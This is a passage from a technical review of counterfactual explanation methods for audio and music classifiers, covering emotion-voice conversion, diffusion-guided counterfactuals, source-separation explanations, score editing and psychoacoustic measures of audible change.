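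The conversion preserved the speaker's identity fairly well, but nearly seven in ten of the converted voices did not get the target label, so they weren't valid counterfactuals for that emotion. The similarity score is $e^{-\mathrm{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared difference from the original, so a perfect copy would score 1. The reason for synthesising voices was to get closer to the original than a real recording of another emotion would be. The table doesn't show that this happened, because real recordings are given a score of 1 by convention.

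RexNet also describes how the two voices differ by labelling each of six vocal cues "higher", "lower" or "similar", for example "lower loudness". These labels were right 71.9% of the time with converted voices and 71.6% with real ones, which is surprising because the converted voices were much worse. A likely reason is that the correct answers came from average differences between emotions across the dataset, and the network that predicts them also receives an internal summary of both emotions. It could get many answers right from the emotions alone, whatever the second clip sounded like.

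### Two studies with real voices

Zhang and Lim judged the converted voices too poor to use in their user studies. As the counterfactual, they instead used a real recording of the same actor speaking the same words with another emotion. They also chose only clips that the system had labelled correctly and explained coherently.

The smaller study asked 14 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to think aloud during an online audio call. For each of three clips, they named the emotion, saw the system's answer with some combination of explanations, and could then change their own answer. Before seeing any explanation, several were already listening for cues like those in RexNet, such as shrillness or a flat tone. One compared the clip with an imagined neutral version, which is a mental counterfactual. Others relied on whether the voice rose or fell at the end of the sentence, which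 none of the six cues captures.

Many participants found the recordings of other emotions intuitive, but one still mistook a sad clip for "neutral" after comparing it with the alternatives, and another could hear little difference between "neutral" and "calm". One participant used the verbal cues to confirm a judgement, another found them too abstract, and a third disagreed with the system's description of two clips as similar in speaking rate. Such disagreement is to be expected if the cues describe the typical difference between two emotions rather than the difference between the two clips.

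For the larger study, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 14 who never played a clip. Each participant was assigned at random to one of five groups:

- no explanation
- a coloured bar marking the moments that mattered most
- recordings of other emotions
- those recordings with the cues in words
- all three kinds of explanation together

After eight practice clips with the right answers revealed, each participant labelled 16 more in the main trials, where they saw the explanation but not the system's answer. They spread 100 points over the possible emotions, and the main measure was how many points went to the correct one. The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between clips, emotions and participants, and used a strict significance threshold of 0.005.

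Only the group with recordings and cues did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.0007). The group with recordings alone came close to significance (p = 0.016). Each p-value compares one group with the no-explanation group, so these results do not establish that the cues added anything to the recordings. The coloured bar did not help, and neither did all three explanations together, even though participants rated the full set as helpful. Participants took 26.1 seconds per clip with all three explanations and 21.0 seconds with none, but the difference was not significant.

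Zhang and Lim regard the task as a test of whether people can predict the system, but the system had labelled every clip correctly, so a participant who ignored it and recognised the emotion would have scored just as well. The recordings helped with recognising the emotion, because someone who has heard the same actor sound angry, sad and calm will be better at naming the actor's mood, without having learned anything about how the classifier works. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, listening to the recording of each, and choosing the best match. Including clips that the system had mislabelled would have separated the ability to predict the system from the ability to recognise emotion.

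The study therefore supports giving people a second voice to compare, preferably with some words about the difference. It offers no evidence on generated counterfactuals, since none of its participants heard one. One participant complained that the recordings were all "slightly far away" from the clip, which is some reason to try a synthetic voice that is closer to it. Zhang and Lim suggest using newer voice converters to make one.

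### Guiding a diffusion model

According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models have become the standard generator for counterfactual images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the original $x$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in many small steps, and after $t$ steps the result is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

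where $\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0. At $\alpha_t = 0.64$, for instance, the mixture is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to undo one step at a time, so that starting from pure noise it ends at a new image. To steer the outcome, classifier guidance adds a small push at each step in the direction that makes the desired label more likely.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to explain a classifier in this way. Their method, DiME, begins with the image to be explained and adds only some noise, which blurs the details and leaves the overall layout in place. It then removes the noise under guidance:

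1. Add noise to the original up to step 60 of 200.
2. From the current noisy image, run the denoiser all the way to a clean image. Run the classifier on it and compute the gradient of a loss that combines the target label with similarity to the original.
3. Divide the gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, to convert it from the clean image to the noisy one, and take a single denoising step with the gradient as a push.
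4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.
5. If the label hasn't changed, give the target label more weight and start again.

In symbols, the push in step 3 shifts the average of the next image from $\mu(z_t)$ to

$$\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\, \nabla_{z_t} L$$

where $\Sigma(z_t)$ is the variance of the denoising step and $L$ is the loss.

Step 2 is needed because an ordinary classifier has not been trained on noisy images, so its gradients on them are of little use. When Jeanneret and colleagues skipped the clean image and applied the classifier to the noisy one, only 19.7% of labels changed, against 97.9% for the full method. An audio classifier trained on clean recordings would presumably have the same difficulty. Because of step 2, one explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model, roughly the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 60.

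These experiments all used photographs of faces, and the classifier judged whether a person was smiling or young. DiME preserves more of the original image than methods that compress it into a latent code, because the noise never completely removes the original. It still distorted unusual items such as pendants and hands.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) makes the procedure more than 30 times faster. It replaces the long denoising run in step 2 with a single estimate, found by having the network predict the noise and then solving the mixing equation above for $x$. It also changes only the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (5% of the image for the smile label) and restores the rest from the original at every step. On a spectrogram, this restriction would confine the edit to certain frequencies at certain moments, making it much easier to describe.

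Video is the more instructive comparison for sound because both unfold in time. In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) argue that starting from a partly noised original is a mistake when the classifier responds to movement, because the late denoising steps mostly settle texture and come too late to change who moves where. If the same holds for sound, DiME's approach might make a calm voice harsher but could hardly speed it up or lengthen its pauses.

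An alternative method treats the initial noise as a latent code. The diffusion model produces a video from a first frame and a block of random noise, and for a given frame the noise determines everything that follows. The method first adjusts the noise until the model roughly reproduces the original video. It then uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the noise further until the label changes, while a penalty keeps the colours and general look the same. In one result, a person who was waving in the original video points at something instead. When the first stage was skipped, a video meant to change a man's salute to a cheer also showed him taking an unnecessary step to the right. A four-second video took about two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

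Nobody appears to have published a diffusion counterfactual for an audio classifier, although the components exist. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes several systems that map a recording back to the noise or code that would have produced it, then regenerate it with a change the user requested, such as another instrument, genre or mood. To explain a classifier, such a system would need the classifier's gradient in place of the user's request. *AudioGenX* (2025), the closest work by name, applies counterfactual reasoning to a model that generates audio from text, not to a classifier. It looks for the parts of the input whose removal changes the generated sound most.

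### The generator's own habits

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that all counterfactual methods that use generative models explain one black box with another. When a generated image gets a new label, its difference from the original may reflect the classifier's boundary, what the generator has learned a normal image looks like, or an artifact of the search, and the image alone isn't enough to tell which.

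The siren classifier shows how this can mislead. With a generator that ties the treble to the bass, the counterfactual raised both bands by 10 dB. More bass lowers this classifier's score, but the generator could not raise the treble without it. If the generator had instead learned from recordings in which the treble goes up as the bass goes down, with $H = 110 - L$, the same original would need about 3.3 dB less bass and 3.3 dB more treble. The two explanations change the bass in opposite directions, even though the classifier is the same.

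A generator can also be unable to produce the feature that the classifier relies on. If a classifier labels voices "sad" because of a hum in the equipment that recorded the sad clips, a generator trained on clean speech can't add the hum. The search will change something else, perhaps slowing the voice, and the explanation will look sensible but hide the fault. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) requires that when a model relies on an irrelevant background, the counterfactual expose this in a form that people understand. It also asks for several different counterfactuals per input, which would make the hum more likely to appear in one of them, provided that the generator can produce it.

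Each component added from outside the classifier increases the risk that the explanation reflects that component instead. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) notes that an external encoder can introduce its own bias. Wang and colleagues criticise diffusion methods that borrow gradients from a second, more robust classifier, or that name the target class in a text prompt, because part of the explanation then comes from something other than the classifier being explained. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, go further and use no classifier at all. They learn what distinguishes two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swap only those features. They count it as an advantage that the result is less sensitive to a classifier's biases, which is true for someone studying the data, but someone checking a classifier needs to find those biases.

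The converter in RexNet falls in between, since it learns from both real examples of each emotion and a classifier's labels. An optional step in the method from Cao and colleagues also falls in between. It pushes a counterfactual beyond the classifier's boundary to make it more typical of the new class. Adding these images to the training data of a weak galaxy classifier raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding counterfactuals that had stopped at the boundary lowered it to 79.7%. The pushed images were evidently more faithful to real galaxies, and they therefore reveal less about where the weak classifier's boundary lies.

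The simplest reply to the objection is to run the generator without guidance from the classifier's gradient. When Jeanneret and colleagues did this, adding and removing noise alone changed the label of 8.6% of the faces, compared with 97.9% with guidance, so guidance causes most of the label changes. But this comparison shows only what caused the label to change, and the generator may still have contributed much of what a viewer sees.

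Wang and colleagues keep the text prompt fixed and neutral, such as "This is a synthetic video", so that only the classifier's feedback steers the generator towards the target. When the target was "kicking", the generated person never kicked and kept stepping backwards. In the training videos, many kicks are aimed at a second person who steps back to avoid them, and the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the dodge. This suggests that the method can work, because a generator that imposed its own representation of kicking would have shown a kick. However, they had fine-tuned the generator on the same videos, which made stepping back easy for it to produce. Running the classifier on real footage of people walking backwards would be a cleaner test.

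Another check, from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), is to retrain the classifier and see whether the counterfactual also changes the label the new version gives. A change that works on both versions is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one set of weights. The check is good at catching adversarial examples but poor at catching the generator's biases, because a generator that always produces a typical example of the target class would pass easily. It may also reject a correct explanation if the fault is specific to the original classifier.

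Swapping the generator addresses the objection more directly. If two generators trained on different recordings both return a slower voice, the slowness probably isn't an artifact of either one. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for time series, lets the generator be swapped but warns against choosing the one that makes the explanations score best, because a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness while making the test behind that measure less meaningful. The paper instead checks the generator separately, by measuring how often real values fall within the ranges it predicts. The error was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is perfect, and the predictions were poor where the explanations had looked most faithful.

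Undoing parts of the change also helps show which parts were needed to change the label. In the first siren counterfactual, returning the bass to 60 dB while leaving the treble at 60 dB gives a score of 1, so the label is still "siren" and the extra bass was unnecessary. With a generated voice, someone could restore the original loudness or pace and run the classifier again. The generator may not be able to produce the restored version, so this test gives up some of the plausibility that the generator provides.

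Kelly and colleagues don't use a generator. For an image labelled healthy, they find the most similar image labelled diseased and use the ReX tool to extract a smallest set of pixels sufficient for that label. They then choose a small rectangle in the healthy image and move the brightness of its pixels, step by step, towards values found in the extracted set. If the label doesn't change, they enlarge the rectangle. On brain scans and photographs of skin, the altered images changed the label and stayed closer to the originals than images made by generative methods. Every altered value can be traced to a real image. However, the method transfers brightness values without their arrangement, so the patch may not look like a tumour.

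Kelly and colleagues accept this because they aim to audit the classifier, and a meaningless patch that produces the label "diseased" is a fault worth finding. An equivalent method for sound would copy the strengths of certain frequencies from a similar clip with another label. It would avoid a generator's biases, but it could easily produce faint or noisy edits that explain nothing to a listener.

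## Changes a listener can name: instruments, words, pitch and notes

A search can be limited to edits that already have a description. If it can only remove the drums, bass, vocals or guitar, every result can be stated in a sentence, such as "without the drums, the classifier would not call it rock". RexNet produced a second voice and then put the difference into words, whereas the methods below start with a named change and then make it.

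### Removing instruments

For music, source separation software can split a finished recording into stems, which are separate tracks for instruments or groups of instruments. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *audioLIME*, combined such software with LIME, a general method that explains a classifier by switching parts of its input on and off. SoundLIME switches off rectangles of a spectrogram, but a note spreads over many separate frequencies and overlaps with other instruments, so a rectangle rarely contains one whole sound. AudioLIME switches off stems instead:

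1. Separate the recording into stems and, optionally, cut each stem into stretches of time.
2. Write each possible mix as a list of ones and zeros. If the stems are piano, drums, vocals and bass, then 0101 means drums and bass only.
3. Run the classifier on the mixes.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the ones and zeros. Its weights are the explanation.

For one song that a music tagger labelled "rock", the components with the highest weights contained a drum kit and a distorted guitar.

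That explanation sounds right, but this is only weak evidence that it is. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) therefore tested audioLIME on a case with a known answer. Networks were trained to distinguish mixes with a guitar from mixes with a piano, but every guitar mix also had drums and no piano mix did. On new mixes with the same pairing, the networks were right 99.9% of the time. When the drums accompanied the piano instead, accuracy fell to 12.6%, so the networks had mostly learned to detect drums. AudioLIME ranked the drums as the most important source in over 99% of the piano mixes that the networks labelled "guitar", whether it used separated stems or the original tracks. On untrained networks its rankings were random, as they should be.

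The weights are still attributions, and different rules can produce the same weights, as in the example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues. Equal weights for the drums and the guitar therefore don't show that removing the drums would change the "rock" label, because the guitar alone might be enough to keep it.

Getting the counterfactual would take almost no extra work. Four to six stems give only 16 to 64 mixes, so Haunschmid and colleagues could run the classifier on all of them. Anyone with those results can look up the smallest set of stems whose removal changes the label. Few of the searches described so far guarantee that the change they find is the smallest.

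Removing a whole stem is a coarse edit, though. In 478 three-second excerpts from six songs tagged "Hip-Hop", the vocals contributed most to the tag, but the researchers could not determine from audioLIME which aspect of the voice mattered. It could have been the rhythm of the delivery or just the presence of speech. Turning a stem down gradually until the label changes would give a smaller edit that is still easy to describe, such as making the vocals 6 dB quieter.

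*MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) explains music classifiers that use both lyrics and sound. It cuts each song into ten stretches, separates each stretch into vocals, drums, bass and everything else, and treats every word of the lyrics as a further component. The 40 audio components alone allow about a trillion mixes, so MusicLIME samples 5,000 combinations per song and can no longer be certain of finding the smallest set. Averaged over many songs, the label "hip hop" depended most on words, "punk" most on sounds, and "pop" on both.

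MusicLIME removes a word from the lyrics text but leaves it in the recording. The classifier then receives lyrics that don't match the audio, and its training data may not have included any such mismatches.

### Silencing words and shifting the voice

Spoken words are easier to isolate than instruments because they mostly come one at a time. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, used speech recognition software to find where each word begins and ends. They then silenced one word at a time and measured how far the probability of the original label fell. For a label $k$ and a recording $x$, the score of word $x_i$ is

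$$r(x_i) = f(k \mid x) - f(k \mid x \setminus x_i)$$

A second version follows LIME and silences several words at once. García-Peguinho and colleagues found that no replacement for a missing sound is neutral, and this applies to both versions.

In one test command, "Turn up the bedroom heat", a network had to recognise an action, an object and a location. The word "bedroom" scored 0.997 for the location and "turn" scored 0.25 for the action. By the formula above, a score of 0.997 means the probability fell to 0.003 or less, so the label must have changed. A score of 0.25 is too low to show whether the label changed.

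Pastor and colleagues also edited how the words sounded. They shifted the pitch by up to five semitones (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next), changed the duration to between 55% and 145% of the original, added white noise, and simulated the echo of rooms of several sizes. For each kind of edit, they averaged the fall in probability over all its strengths. The average doesn't show the point at which the label changes, but some of the individual results are counterfactual explanations.

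In one clip, a laughing speaker says "It's really romantic", and the network labelled it "happy" with a probability of 0.95. When the researchers lowered the pitch by half a semitone, the probability of "happy" fell to 0.329 and the label became "neutral". The explanation is that the clip would have been labelled "neutral" if the voice had been slightly lower, and listeners can play the edited clip. Half a semitone was the smallest shift the researchers tried, so a smaller one might also have changed the label.

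Such a small shift is also suspicious. It lowers every frequency by only about 3%, and a speaker's pitch normally varies much more than that within a sentence. The network may instead have responded to traces that pitch-shifting software can leave in the sound. The researchers acknowledge that they still have to investigate the software's effect.

Two of their results suggest that pitch itself mattered. Lowering the pitch of this clip reduced the probability by 0.82 on average, while raising the pitch with the same software reduced it by only 0.26. In 50 clips labelled "sad", shifting the pitch made little difference on average, but changing the speed made a large difference. If the network had been responding only to traces of the software, shifting the pitch would probably have lowered the probability for the sad clips too.

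A change that greatly lowers a label's probability is a counterfactual only if the label changes. For a speaker asking "What am I gonna do, huh?", raising the pitch by five semitones lowered the probability of "sad" from 0.98 to 0.6, but the label stayed the same.

Echo had a stronger effect than pitch on both clips. It lowered the probability of the label by an average of 0.94 for the happy clip and 0.98 for the sad one. Since a speaker's emotion doesn't depend on the size of the room, this suggests a fault in the network. The researchers found it because they had included echo among their edits.

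They also asked 35 people with some knowledge of machine learning to rate the word scores for voice commands from 1 to 4. The average was 3.13 for English and 3.37 for Italian. These ratings measure whether an explanation matches what people expect, and an accurate explanation of a faulty classifier should surprise them. The study did not cover the edits to pitch, speed, noise or echo.

### Rewriting the notes

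Changes to a musical score are the easiest to name, because a score already consists of separate notes. *MUSE-Explainer* (Hilaire, Karystinaios and Widmer, 2025) searches for counterfactuals in the strict sense, but for classifiers that take scores as input rather than audio. The classifier in the experiments predicts whether a given note marks a perfect authentic cadence, a chord progression that gives a musical phrase a conclusive ending.

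The classifier receives the score as a graph in which every note is a point. Links connect notes that start together, notes that follow directly, notes that overlap and notes separated by a rest. A search that altered these links freely could create two notes that both start together and follow each other, which no score can contain. Edited spectrograms that match no possible sound have the same problem. MUSE-Explainer avoids it by allowing just five operations:

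- change a note's pitch
- move a note's start to the start of another note
- change its duration to a standard value, such as a quarter note
- add a note
- remove a note

The loss resembles the objective from Wachter and colleagues. For an original score $\mathcal{G}$, an edited score $G$ and a target label $y$, it is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ent}\bigl(f(G), y\bigr) + \lambda_{nd}\, D_{nd}(G, \mathcal{G}) + \lambda_{gp}\, D_{gp}(G, \mathcal{G})$$

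The first term, a cross-entropy, is large when the classifier gives the target label a low probability. $D_{nd}$ adds up the differences between the notes, including notes added or removed. $D_{gp}$ is an edit distance between the two graphs, computed from the links that the edits added or removed. A small neural network proposes an operation and its details, and training on this loss improves the proposal over 50 or 100 rounds. MUSE-Explainer then applies the edit and starts again from the edited score. Ten repetitions give ten scores, each with one more edit than the last.

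Hilaire and colleagues tested this on five pieces from Mozart's piano sonatas, with five runs per piece. They set $\lambda$ to 2 and gave both distance terms a weight of either 0.1 or 0.01. The last two columns show how often the search reached the target label.

| Weight on distance | Training rounds | From cadence to no cadence | From no cadence to cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 92% | 20% |
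| 0.1 | 100 | 100% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 96% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92% | 32% |

Each percentage comes from 25 runs, so 8% is two successes and 32% is eight. The differences within a column therefore mean little, but the difference between the columns is real. Removing a cadence took an average of 1.4 to 2.3 edits, and creating one took 1.6 to 5 when it worked. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the classifier's bias towards "no cadence", since most notes are not part of one. Creating a cadence may also be harder because several notes have to fit together, and one wrong note can spoil it.

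In their worked example, the music resolves to its home chord, but some notes of the previous chord continue into it before resolving. Removing one of these suspended notes changed the label to "no cadence". A musician can see and hear what changed, and the researchers consider this kind of edit informative. The home chord still arrives, however, so a listener might well still hear a cadence. If so, the new label is wrong, and the edited score is also an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition.

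Hilaire and colleagues argue that their five operations keep the music coherent. The operations do guarantee a playable score, but the loss doesn't penalise a note that no one would expect in Mozart. Some edits are also hard to interpret. An added note may change the label because it breaks a chord or because the classifier responds to some property of the note itself, and the edit alone doesn't show which.

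Explaining a classifier of recordings in this way would require turning each edited score into sound. This is realistic for synthesised music. The collection Haunschmid and colleagues used for their guitar and piano test comes with the digital scores from which its audio was made, so a researcher could change one note, synthesise the piece again and run the classifier. With a live recording, musicians would have to play the piece again, and the new performance would differ from the original in far more than one note.

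### Playing the part that supports a label

Source separation works best for a few familiar instruments, and it is little use for a classifier of barking dogs and chainsaws. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, learn the components from the data instead. They use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram $X$ as

$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of frequencies, and each row of $H$ gives the strength of one pattern over time. For a collection of 50 kinds of environmental sound, they learned 100 patterns.

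A second network then reads the classifier's internal layers and produces an $H$ that should reconstruct the recording when multiplied by $W$ and reproduce the classifier's output when put through a simple formula. The formula's weights show which patterns contributed most to the label. The method keeps those patterns, discards the rest and turns the result back into sound, using the original phases. The method doesn't name the patterns, but a listener can, for example by recognizing an alarm once the background noise is removed.

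To check the result, Parekh and colleagues removed the selected patterns and ran the classifier on what was left. The median fall in the label's probability was 0.002 with the strictest selection and 0.113 with the most generous. Removing the same number of random patterns lowered the probability by less than 0.0001. The selected patterns clearly matter more than random ones, but a fall of 0.113 rarely changes a confident label. The researchers also warn that the removal may add artefacts that affect the classifier unpredictably.

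L-MAC, the masking method from Paissan and colleagues, includes this removal in its training. A network called a decoder reads the classifier's internal layers and produces a mask $M$ for the spectrogram $X$. With $y$ as the label that the classifier gave the whole recording, the training loss is

$$\lambda_{in}\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(M \odot X),\, y\bigr) - \lambda_{out}\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(f((1-M) \odot X),\, y\bigr) + R(M)$$

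Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$. Substituting this gives

$$-\lambda_{in} \log p_y(M \odot X) + \lambda_{out} \log p_y\bigl((1-M) \odot X\bigr) + R(M)$$

The first term shrinks when the classifier gives the selected part the original label with high confidence, and the second shrinks when it gives the rest of the sound that label with low confidence. Training therefore favours a mask that selects a part whose removal lowers the original label's score. $R(M)$ includes a penalty on the mask's size, which works like the distance term of a counterfactual search because the edit removes whatever the mask selects.

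This comes close to a counterfactual search, but no term requires the label to change, and the loss does not depend on the probability at which it changes. With two labels, lowering $p_y$ from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but reduces $\log p_y$ by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces $\log p_y$ by 2.3, even though the label has already changed.

The edit may also be larger than necessary, because the first term favours a mask that selects enough of the sound to produce the label on its own, much like a sufficient subset in FreqReX. Finally, the listener hears only the part that L-MAC selects, but the counterfactual, if there is one, is the remainder.

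The remainders may often be valid counterfactuals anyway. On environmental sounds mixed with speech, the masks covered about 5% of the spectrogram on average. Removing the masked parts lowered the original label's score by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.35 for removing the entire spectrogram. These averages don't show how many labels changed, but running the classifier on each remainder would. Where the label had changed, a listener could compare the original with the remainder.

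In a listening study, 15 people rated how well each extract matched the part of the recording that belonged to the label, taking sound quality into account. On five new mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64 out of 100 and Listen to Interpret 50.8. Extra training that kept the extract closer to the full recording raised L-MAC's rating to about 67 but made its extracts somewhat less faithful to the classifier. *LMAC-TD* (2024) produced the waveform directly instead of reusing the original phases, which improved the sound quality and kept faithfulness about the same.

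### What the names leave out

The main weakness of named edits is that a classifier may depend on something the list doesn't name. Haunschmid and colleagues mention a genre classifier that benefited from information below 20 hertz, which people can't hear. Separation software would have to assign that sound to some stem, perhaps the bass. Removing the bass could then change the label, so "without the bass" would be a valid counterfactual but name the wrong cause. Pastor and colleagues leave the pauses between words out of their word scores because they assume pauses don't affect the label. If a deepfake detector had learned to use the silence before speech, that assumption would hide the most important feature.

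An attribution method can miss a cause even when it lies entirely within one component. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, made tiny alterations to music that changed the output of a singing detector, so they knew what had caused the new label. They ran LIME with the spectrogram divided into 20 blocks. When they kept only the alterations inside the three blocks LIME ranked highest, the label changed in just 21% to 53% of cases. In another test, they altered only one block, and LIME identified it less than half the time. LIME did find large shapes they had drawn on the spectrogram by hand.

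One likely reason is that switching off a block removes the music in it along with the alteration, and the music may affect the score more. The drums in the guitar and piano test were an easier case because they were prominent and had their own stem. A search that checks the label after every named edit avoids such false rankings because each result has been checked on the edited sound, but it can still miss the cause or misname it.

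Imperfect separation makes an explanation more likely to name the wrong instrument. A separated drum stem may contain some guitar, and the mix without it may contain traces of drums. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026) notes that the developers of HTDemucs, a separation program, acknowledge that it has difficulty with pianos. Music models can also respond to the separation itself. In *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (2026), a model that compared songs instrument by instrument was right 90.4% of the time with separated stems and 87.4% with the true ones. The paper suggests that the separated stems kept useful traces of the rest of the music.

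Such artefacts appear only when a stem is missing. Adding all the stems back together doesn't reveal them, because the errors in one stem cancel those in the others and the sum can match the original recording exactly. Comparing the separated stems with the true ones is a better test, and the guitar and piano networks passed it, but true stems are rarely available for the recording that someone wants explained. A practical substitute is to remove the drums with two different separation programs and check whether the label changes both times.

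Newer separation methods may let explanations name more parts of a recording. The system in *Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery* (2026) finds which stems a recording contains instead of starting from a fixed set. Naming those stems is a separate problem. When the researchers asked MusicFlamingo, a language model built for music, to list the stems in a recording, it scored 0.82 out of 1 for broad groups of instruments but only 0.33 for individual instruments.

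## Judging whether a changed sound is plausible

An edit that is easy to describe can still spoil a recording. Removing the drums from a song may leave faint traces of them, and slowing a voice down may make it sound robotic. It is hard to judge whether the result is still plausible, partly because people use the word for different things. They may mean that nobody can hear the change, that the result sounds real, or that only the relevant feature has changed, leaving others such as the words, the speaker or the melody intact.

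Suppose a classifier labels a recording of a woman reading a sentence "calm", and labels all of these versions "sad":

| Changed version | Can people hear the change? | Does it sound like a real recording? | Are the words and speaker the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reading with a very faint alteration | no | yes | yes |
| The same reading with a metallic buzz | yes | no | yes |
| A man sadly reading another sentence | yes | yes | no |
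| Static in place of the voice | yes | no | no |
| The same woman reading the sentence slowly and flatly | yes | yes | yes |

An inaudible change can't make a recording sound less real or alter its words for a listener, so the last two answers in the top row have to be "yes". The other answers can vary independently. For example, *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) describes speech cut into pieces of 5 to 50 milliseconds, with each piece played backwards. People still understand it perfectly, although no one would take it for an ordinary recording.

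Only the slow, flat reading explains the label to a listener. A good counterfactual should usually be audible, because an inaudible change is of little use to anyone but an engineer. Most available measures and tests come from work on speech compression or on attacks, where the best change is one nobody notices. A perfect score on them can therefore be a bad sign for an explanation.

### What people can't hear

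A sound may be too faint to hear even in a silent room. The faintest audible level depends on frequency, and a formula usually credited to Ernst Terhardt approximates it, in decibels, as

$$T(f) = 3.64 f^{-0.8} - 6.5\, e^{-0.6 (f - 3.3)^2} + 0.001 f^4$$

with $f$ in kilohertz. The threshold is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1 kHz, −5 dB at 3.3 kHz, where hearing is keenest, and 51 dB at 15 kHz. A 15 dB tone is therefore audible at 1 kHz but not at 100 Hz.

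A louder sound can also cover a fainter one, which is called masking. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a standard way to calculate the masking threshold. They measure the distance between two frequencies in Barks, a scale that divides most of the hearing range into 24 bands, within which sounds mask one another strongly. For a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, the threshold at the tone's own frequency is about 62 dB. It falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies and by only about 16 dB per Bark towards higher ones. Working through the formulas gives these thresholds:

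| Frequency of the added tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold next to the 70 dB tone |
|---|---|---|
| 900 Hz | 4 dB | 44 dB |
| 1,100 Hz | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,500 Hz | 2 dB | 19 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 0 dB | 0 dB |

A 40 dB tone would be inaudible at 900 or 1,100 Hz but obvious at 1,500 or 2,000 Hz. The size of a change in decibels is therefore a poor guide to whether a listener will hear it unless we also know what else is playing.

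These thresholds are approximate. They vary from person to person, and two tones close in frequency can make the loudness flutter, which makes the fainter one noticeable. The formulas also depend on how loud the sound is played, which the listener controls. Qin and colleagues treat the strongest component as if it played at 96 dB, which is very loud. Louder sounds mask higher frequencies more effectively, so this assumption can classify audible changes as masked. For example, if a change is one Bark above a strong 1 kHz component and 20 dB weaker, the formulas count it as masked when the component plays at 96 dB. With the volume 30 dB lower, they place the change about 6 dB above the threshold.

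### Masking as a penalty in the search

To use masking in a search, Qin and colleagues replaced the usual distance with a penalty on the audible part of the change. For one short window of sound, the penalty is

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\, 0\}$$

where $K$ is the number of frequencies, $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the change at frequency $k$, and $\theta(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording there. Suppose the change has levels of 40, 50, 25 and −5 dB at the four frequencies in the table above. Only the 25 dB component exceeds its threshold, by 6 dB, so the penalty is 6/4, or 1.5. The 50 dB component is the strongest but costs nothing.

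The researchers wanted to make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as a sentence of their choice. They minimised $\ell_{net} + \alpha \ell_\theta$, where $\ell_{net}$ measures how far the transcription is from that sentence. Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so they first found a small change without the penalty $\ell_\theta$, then refined it with the penalty over 4,000 steps. Every 20 steps, they raised $\alpha$ by a fifth if the recogniser still output the chosen sentence. Every 50 steps, they lowered it by a fifth if it didn't. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) uses masking thresholds in much the same way, to stop listeners from hearing changes to the input of noise-removal software.

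This penalty would be a poor distance term for a counterfactual search. It doesn't penalize inaudible changes, so the search would use them whenever they were enough to change the label. The search could instead use the same threshold to delete every inaudible part of the change before each run of the classifier, so that only audible parts could affect the label. The result might still be static, since audible changes don't have to be meaningful.

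### Measures that compare a sound with its original

The oldest measure of a change is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the original with the energy of the difference:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_n x_n^2}{\sum_n (x'_n - x_n)^2}$$

Like any distance between raw samples, signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can rate silence as closer to a tone than a slightly delayed copy of that tone is. *Dompteur* used a version of SNR to assess altered speech, but treated it as only a rough guide to what people hear.

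Three measures designed for speech come closer to what people hear:

- PESQ, a telephone industry standard, lines up the two recordings in time, converts both to estimates of loudness at each moment and frequency, and turns the differences into a quality score.
- ViSQOL compares patches of the two spectrograms and scores how similar their structure is.
- STOI predicts how intelligible speech is. In each of a set of frequency bands, it measures how closely the rise and fall of the changed sound follows the original over stretches of about 0.4 seconds.

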